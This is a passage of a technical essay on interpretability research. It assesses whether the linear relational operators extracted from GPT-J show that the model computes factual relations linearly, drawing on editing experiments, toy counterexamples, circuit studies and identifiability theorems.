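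This suggests another possible explanation for the chief executive result. The derivatives show which changes in a company's state would push the output towards a given name, but companies with different executives may not actually differ in that way. If they don't, edits can succeed while predictions fail, as Hernandez and colleagues found.

Some evidence suggests that the directions aren't entirely dormant. Chanin and colleagues' accuracy scores show that real subjects differ along the inverted directions in line with their answers. Makelov and colleagues also consider edits to the full hidden state less risky than edits inside an MLP layer, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position has to go through the hidden state. This protection is incomplete for the operator, because information leaks around the edited position.

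A researcher could check this directly by projecting the states of all the musicians onto the directions that the edit uses, discarding the directions along which musicians hardly differ, and repeating the edit with the rest. If "guitar" were still the top prediction, a dormant pathway would be an unlikely explanation. After the edit, the researcher could also have GPT-J complete a sentence about where Miles Davis was born. If the output were still "Alton", the edit would have changed only the instrument, whereas Cat Stevens's birthplace would mean that it had changed whom the state represents.

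### Edit success and the location of a fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a successful edit at a given layer, such as layer 6, shows that the model stores or reads the fact there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knows. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject, restored the model's clean internal states a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then used ROME, a method that changes an MLP layer's weights, to make the model state a falsehood instead.

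ROME worked at almost every layer tested. On average, it achieved 99% of the maximum possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer except the last. Edit success barely depended on where the fact seemed to be stored, and the correlation between the two at layer 6 was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the fact's apparent location raised this to 94.8%.

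Makelov and colleagues propose that this happens because a ROME edit can create a pathway in a layer unrelated to the fact. They show that the edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction inside the MLP, and that this intervention almost completely stops working without its disconnected part.

ROME changes weights permanently, while the operator's edit changes one state in one run, so the numbers don't carry over to the operator. The warning still applies, because Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer by causality, and that layer needn't be where the model reads the relation. In Llama-2-7B, Chanin and colleagues found that edits worked best with operators from early layers, while accuracy kept rising up to layer 19.

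Hase and colleagues also found that two measures can match on average without being linked at the level of individual facts. Earlier work had found that average edit success matched average location, but the match disappeared when Hase and colleagues looked at one fact at a time. The correlation of 0.84 between causality and faithfulness also compares averages, one per relation. A stricter test would look within a single relation, for example by checking whether edits succeed more often for musicians whose instruments the operator predicts correctly.

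ROME's evaluation also uses reworded questions and questions about similar subjects that the edit should not affect. Reworded questions would suit the operator too. Questions about similar subjects make sense only for lasting changes to the model, but questions about another relation would serve the same purpose for the operator.

### Inserting the operator's output

Editing *s* tests the operator in reverse. To test it as a replacement, a researcher would put its output into the model and let the model keep running. The faithfulness protocol barely does this, because it sends the output straight to the decoder head, after the last layer. The model also cannot continue from that output to a second token, because it would need to attend to the states that every layer produced at the end of the prompt, and the operator supplies only the last layer's state.

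Researchers could test the operator inside the model if it predicted a state from before the final layer. With "Miles Davis plays the" as the prompt, they would apply the operator to Cat Stevens's state, insert the result at the last position after, say, layer 21, and run the remaining layers. If they used Miles Davis's state instead, those layers could retrieve "trumpet" from the state at "Davis", and even a useless operator would appear to work. Inserting the model's own layer-21 state for Cat Stevens would show the best possible result, and inserting the operator's output for an average musician would show how much of the effect comes from the operator's constant term. Comparing the probabilities of all tokens would reveal damage that doesn't change the top token.

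Researchers who have recently retested the operator were mostly studying other questions. Merullo and colleagues edited subject states, but they did so to relate the scores to the training data. Rohweder and colleagues used swaps and Valer and colleagues used a probe, neither of which changes the running model.

*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) describes a more closely related experiment. Wang looked for hidden states that carry the relation and nothing about the subject, and found them at the last token of the prompt. Transplanting these states into runs on other facts changed which relation the model answered, so the model can use a state from another run at that position. But Wang's states came from the model itself, and an operator's output may differ from them in ways that affect the remaining layers without changing what the decoder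 head predicts.

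## From matching answers to a claim about mechanism

Predictions and edits are the two main kinds of evidence that a model computes some relations almost linearly. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An operator built from a few subjects gives the model's answer for other subjects.
2. It does this more often than a constant answer or a generic readout would.
3. Edits computed by inverting the operator make the model give a chosen answer.
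4. Therefore, the model computes the relation in a near-linear way.

Hernandez and colleagues offer evidence for each of the first three statements, and the evidence is fairly good for relations such as capitals. But all three could be true even if the model's computation isn't linear at all.

### A step and a straight line

Suppose a musician's subject state is a single number between −1 and 1, and never exactly zero. The decoder head outputs "guitar" for a positive number and "trumpet" for a negative one. Between the subject state and the decoder head, the model computes a step function, which is −1 for every negative input and 1 for every positive one. The proposed operator is the line *y* = *x*.

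The line and the step always have the same sign, so the operator gives the model's answer for every musician. If half of them play the guitar, a constant answer scores only 50%. Edits computed from the operator also change the model's answer as intended. For a trumpeter at −0.3, the output has to rise from −1 to 1, so inverting the line gives an edit of +2. This moves the state to 1.7, where the step function outputs 1 and the model answers "guitar". Adding 2 works for every trumpeter, and subtracting 2 works for every guitarist.

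The operator scores 100% on faithfulness and 100% on causality, yet the step function is flat everywhere except at one point, where it jumps.

A perfect score does exclude some functions. Suppose the state has two entries, and the model answers "guitar" when they have the same sign and "trumpet" when they don't. For musicians at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no affine map gets more than three answers right, because it can only separate two answers with a straight border. Matching top tokens is therefore evidence about the borders between answers, but it provides almost no evidence about how the output varies while the answer stays the same.

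A good defense of the Jacobian operator against the step example is that only a fitted operator could have produced the line and passed the test. The step function's derivative is zero at every musician, so the Jacobian method would extract a zero matrix, and the resulting operator would give the same answer for everyone.

This protects the method against a perfect step but not a steep curve. The function tanh(3*x*) rises from −0.995 at *x* = −1 to 0.995 at *x* = 1, with a slope of only 0.03 at both points. An operator extracted from two musicians at those points is 0.03*x*. It still has the right sign everywhere, so its faithfulness is 100%, even though a line through the two outputs would be about 34 times steeper.

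### Measurements that would tell them apart

The simplest remedy is to compare the size of the output as well as the answer. At *x* = 0.1, the line gives 0.1 and the step gives 1. In a language model, the output size corresponds to the difference between the decoder head's scores for "guitar" and "trumpet", which a researcher can compute for both the model and the operator.

This comparison fails if every musician sits at exactly −1 or 1, because the line and the step agree there in size as well. The researcher then needs states that lie between those of real subjects. With *s*₁ for Miles Davis and *s*₂ for Cat Stevens, these are

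*s*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*s*₁ + *ts*₂

for values of *t* from 0 to 1. The researcher puts each mixed state into the same prompt, runs the later layers and plots the score difference against *t*. An affine computation gives a straight line (apart from the decoder head's normalisation), while a step gives two flat stretches with a jump between them.

Hernandez and colleagues came close to this test when they measured how far their matrix underestimates changes in the output. They used the fact that the derivatives along a path add up to the total change:

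*F*(*s*₂) − *F*(*s*₁) = ∫ *F*′(*s*) d*s*, taken from *s*₁ to *s*₂

The ratios of 2.5 to 4.3 are the size of this change divided by the change that *W* predicts in the same direction. An affine function would have a ratio of 1. Between *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, the ratio is 1.8 for tanh(*x*), 6.8 for tanh(2*x*) and 34 for tanh(3*x*). By this rough standard, GPT-J's computation curves considerably but is far from a step function. The plot is still needed to show where along the path the change happens, because the ratio uses only the total change.

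States that belong to no real subject, such as one halfway between Miles Davis and Cat Stevens, are relevant to the claim if the success of the editing experiments counts as evidence for it, because those experiments also create such states. If matching answers were the only evidence, a defender could fairly object that the claim concerns only real subjects.

### Other explanations for the second and third premises

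The extracted operator compares well with constant answers and generic readouts for some relations and badly for others. Even where it compares well, a high score for capitals may show mainly that the model's state for a country makes its capital prominent, an explanation Rohweder and colleagues draw from their entity lens. Their results with recombined operators also suggest this, since a matrix from the wrong relation recovered just as many capitals.

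The defenders' best reply is that the entity lens is an average of the model's derivatives, so it could hardly recover the capital if the later layers responded to the country's state in a wildly non-linear way. Prominence and near-linearity are therefore compatible, and a faithful operator may need both. With this reply, defenders can still claim that the model's response is roughly linear, but they give up the claim that each relation has its own linear procedure.

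The editing premise is weaker than it looks, because edits can overshoot or work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. In its favour, the edits in GPT-J succeeded and failed at about the same layers as replacing the whole subject state did. It is reasonable to argue that an operator unrelated to the model's computation would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

### The modest reading

One could object that this standard is too demanding, since Hernandez and colleagues claim only a good approximation. In their conclusion, they call reverse-engineering a model's full mechanism "a daunting task" and say that linear relational embeddings can often approximate relation decoding well. On this reading, the operator summarises how the output state depends on the subject state, and how the model computes one from the other doesn't matter.

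The modest claim is defensible if it specifies what the operator approximates. For many relations in GPT-J, the 2023 evidence supports the claim for the model's top answer, but not for the size of changes in the output or the full set of probabilities.

The paper's stronger claims, such as that language models "employ a simple system" for part of their relational knowledge, need evidence from inside the model.

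### What other studies find inside the box

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments that disable parts of the model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, using only facts that the model completes correctly.

The researchers first decoded the subject state at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers, close to half of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Joe Montana, for instance, GPT-J's state gave "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject position in GPT-2 reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%, so most of the enrichment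 comes from the early MLP layers.

Next, they prevented the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions across several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

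The last stage is extraction. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2, the model's answer was the top token in the attention update to the final position in at least one layer. For MLP updates, the figure was 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject state, so the attention step wasn't merely copying the most prominent word there.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that decoding intermediate states in this way is only approximate, especially in early layers. But the blocking experiments don't depend on this decoding, and they support the same order of events. An operator applied after enrichment would replace the steps in which the relation arrives and the model extracts the answer.

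### How one matrix can summarise many parts

This account helps to explain why an affine operator might work. Leaving normalisation aside, an attention head multiplies the subject state by a fixed matrix *V* and by a weight *a*, which measures how strongly the final position attends to the subject. If the attention weights are about the same for every subject, the heads in a layer together contribute

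*a*₁*V*₁*s* + *a*₂*V*₂*s* + … = (*a*₁*V*₁ + *a*₂*V*₂ + …)*s*

The expression in brackets is a single matrix. Heads that read only the relation add a term that doesn't depend on *s*, so that term becomes part of the constant. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of several such heads with activity from other runs, and the model's performance did not fall on average.

An extracted operator captures the combined effect of a model's components, so it can't show what each one computes. Geva and colleagues found mappings from subjects to attributes in about 150 of GPT-2's attention heads. An operator merges whichever of these heads are active into one matrix, and different combinations of contributions could produce the same matrix. The components don't even have to be linear. If one computes *x*² + 2*x* and another computes 3*x* − *x*², their sum is 5*x*. The operator 5*x* would then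 match their combined output for every input without describing what either component computes.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* presents a theoretical model in which each subject has a vector with one block per relation, and each block holds a code for the answer. The paper proves that two different networks can answer every question from such vectors. One uses a small MLP to select the block for the relation in the prompt. The other has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation. When the relation is fixed, both networks in effect copy one block and drop the others, so the same linear operator summarises both. Faithfulness would be 100% for both, and a researcher who had only the operator couldn't tell which network it came from.

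A good operator also doesn't show where the model stores the fact. The main alternative to block-like subject vectors is an associative memory, in which the facts are in the weights. Suppose France and Italy have vectors **f** and **i** of length one, at right angles to each other, and the later layers multiply the subject's vector by

*W* = **p****f**ᵀ + **r****i**ᵀ

where **p** and **r** are the vectors for Paris and Rome. Multiplying *W* by **f** gives **p**, because the second term vanishes. The derivative at France is the whole of *W*, including the part about Italy. An operator extracted from France alone would therefore answer "Rome" for Italy, even though Italy's vector contains no information about Rome beyond identifying the country. Success on new subjects is usually taken to mean that the subject state holds the answer, but in this case the operator's own matrix holds it.

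*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* distinguishes between these two possibilities in a toy model. After training, the researchers froze the model's MLP and gave the subjects new vectors for an entirely new set of facts. The frozen MLP still selected the right answers, which it could not have done if it were only a table of the old facts.

Pretrained models may combine the two kinds of storage. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that lookups in the early and middle layers enrich the subject state, and that a later step selects from it. There is also some evidence of late lookups. In 39.3% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer.

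A researcher could connect the operator to these parts by measuring the attention weights on prompts about capitals, adding up the weighted head matrices, and carrying the result through the remaining layers. If a few heads reproduced most of *W*, that would locate the operator in the network. Switching off those heads should then remove the relation from both the model and a newly extracted operator.

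### Linear in all equivalent models or in none

*All or None* compares language models that assign the same probability to every next token after every possible text. It shows that, under certain conditions, a relation is linear in all such models or in none of them. This is the strongest theoretical result in this area, and it seems at first to support the claim about mechanism.

The proof is short in the simplest case. Let *f*(*x*) be a model's final-layer vector after the text *x*. The relation *q*, such as "plays the", is linear if one matrix *A* and one constant *a* work for every subject *s*:

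*f*(*s* followed by *q*) = *A f*(*s*) + *a*

Now take an equivalent model with final-layer vectors *g*(*x*) of the same length. If the first model's vectors for texts and tokens vary in every available direction, earlier theorems guarantee an invertible matrix *M* such that *f*(*x*) = *M g*(*x*) for every text. Substituting this into the equation and multiplying by the inverse of *M* gives

*g*(*s* followed by *q*) = *M*⁻¹*AM g*(*s*) + *M*⁻¹*a*

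This is affine too, with a different matrix and constant. Similarly, a straight-line relation between two temperatures stays a straight line when you convert both from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the afternoon temperature is always 1.2 times the morning temperature plus 3 in Celsius, it is 1.2 times the morning temperature minus 1 in Fahrenheit.

*All or None* extends the result to models whose vectors have different lengths or don't vary in every direction. The extension requires that the linear property involve only the parts of the vectors that affect the token scores. The other parts can be distorted in any way without changing the probabilities, so a pattern in them may exist in one model but not in another that gives the same probabilities.

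The theorem shows that if linearity holds for the part of a model's vectors that affects the output, it also holds for every other model with the same probabilities. Linearity in that part is therefore not an accident of how one model's vectors are arranged.

But this is also why the theorem can't support a claim about mechanism. The theorem guarantees that two equivalent models share the property even if their circuits are completely different, so finding the property doesn't help to identify the circuit. A researcher could in principle test for it without looking inside the model. In the simplest case, the equation means that the log-odds of "trumpet" against "guitar" after "Miles Davis plays the" equal a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the log-odds between tokens that could follow "Miles Davis" alone.

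The theorem also concerns a different layer. It uses the final-layer vector for a text that ends with the subject, whereas the operator in the 2023 paper usually starts from an early or middle layer. Two models with the same output probabilities can differ in almost any way at layer 10. Valer and colleagues tested final-layer vectors, but the theorem does not cover their results for middle layers.

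### Models that are only nearly equivalent

Two separately trained language models never have exactly the same probabilities, and the result doesn't hold in general when the probabilities differ even slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects their vectors.

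Roughly, their construction places the vectors for four instruments at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, and gives each musician a vector that points towards the right instrument. It then makes a second model by swapping the instruments at east and south and moving their musicians with them. If the instrument vectors are very long, both models give the right instrument a probability close to 1 for every musician, so their output probabilities are nearly identical. But the vectors for the first model's north and south instruments are opposite in that model and at right angles in the second. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so it can't turn one arrangement into the other.

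Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, had similar accuracy but quite different internal vectors. They also defined another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers, and proved that models close by this measure have similar vectors. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure.

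The same caution applies when comparing an operator with the model it replaces. When the model is nearly certain of each answer, a low KL divergence shows little more than agreement on the top token. Differences in log-probability among the less likely tokens are more informative about the underlying vectors.

### Lessons from other replacement tests

Researchers who study circuits face the same problem of judging a partial copy of a model. They usually switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score depends on how they switch off the rest of the model. The paper tests a well-known circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives an object. The circuit's score changed when the researchers switched off connections instead of whole components. The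 score was also lower when they replaced the missing activity with activity from another sentence than when they used an average over many sentences, and it varied with the number of sentences in the average. The paper concludes that the method of switching off partly determines which algorithm the circuit has to perform.

An operator's score also depends on the components around it, and changing them changes what the score measures. A score of 88% for capitals measures how well an affine map works when it is placed between the model's own early layers and decoder head, with the relation already fixed.

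Several explanations can also pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks that compute logical functions. They found that more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour and more than one algorithm could match its internal states. Tests should therefore compare a faithful operator with specific alternatives, such as a lookup table or a non-linear selector, as well as with simpler linear maps.

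The operator has an advantage here because an affine map is a restricted kind of explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function, however complicated, to map the network's states to the algorithm's steps. They even matched a language model with random weights to an algorithm for a task the model could not perform. The operator's success is informative because the map must be affine and is built from eight examples. Each extra setting that a researcher tunes for each relation weakens that restriction a little.

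Finally, a replacement can match the model's output because of how it was built. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with trained components that are easier to interpret. To study a single prompt, it kept the original model's attention patterns and added corrections for the remaining errors, so the replacement gave exactly the original output. That match is no evidence for the explanation, which the paper tested by intervening on the original model. A tangent at Miles Davis likewise reproduces the output for Miles Davis whatever the model computes, so it can be tested only with other subjects and interventions.
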